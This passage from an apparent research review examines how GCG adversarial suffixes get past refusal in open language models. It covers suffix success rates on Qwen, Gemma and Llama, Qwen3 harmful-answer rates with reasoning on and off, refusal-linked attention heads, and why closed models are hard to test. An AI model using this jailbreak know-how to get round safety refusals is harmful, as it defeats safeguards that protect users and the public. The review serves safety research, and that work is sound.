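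Studying successful suffixes also biases the evidence towards models that are easy to attack. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes optimised for one request worked on an average of 35 per cent of requests in Qwen2.5 1.5B, 11 per cent in Gemma2 2B and 2 per cent in Llama-3.1 8B. GCG failed on the models that Yeo and colleagues used. The few successes against more resistant models may be unusual.

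### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer. This may change how refusal works, because each of the many tokens generated between the chat template and the answer can attend to the request. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared four Qwen3 models with thinking switched on and off. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4.1.

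| Model | Thinking off (%) | Thinking on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 15.4 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.8 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 7.4 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.6 | 23.1 |

In Qwen3 4B, the activations distinguished harmful from harmless requests with thinking on or off. With thinking off, they also distinguished cases where the model would refuse from those where it would comply, especially at the template tokens around the empty space where the reasoning would go. Within the written reasoning, the harmfulness and refusal signals overlapped. Some attention heads attended to the empty space when thinking was off and to the word "assistant" when it was on. Removing these heads weakened the refusal signal more than removing random ones.

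Yan and colleagues made this comparison with plain harmful requests, so it doesn't show what a suffix would do. A suffix that captures attention at the template tokens might lose its effect as the model returns to the request in its reasoning. It might also start a chain of thought in which the model justifies complying. Knockouts at the template tokens and at the reasoning tokens would help distinguish these possibilities.

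### Closed models

Outside researchers can't read the activations of closed frontier models, so they can't measure the refusal projection or block attention in them. None of the mechanistic studies in the table covers such a model. GCG also needs gradients, which outsiders don't have for these models, so they usually test suffixes generated on open models instead. *AttnGCG* (2024), a study of GCG and attention, reports unsatisfactory transfer to Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o, then among the latest closed models. That result is too old to show how often suffixes succeed against the frontier models of 2026. A low success rate also wouldn't show whether the suffixes that do succeed work by capturing attention.
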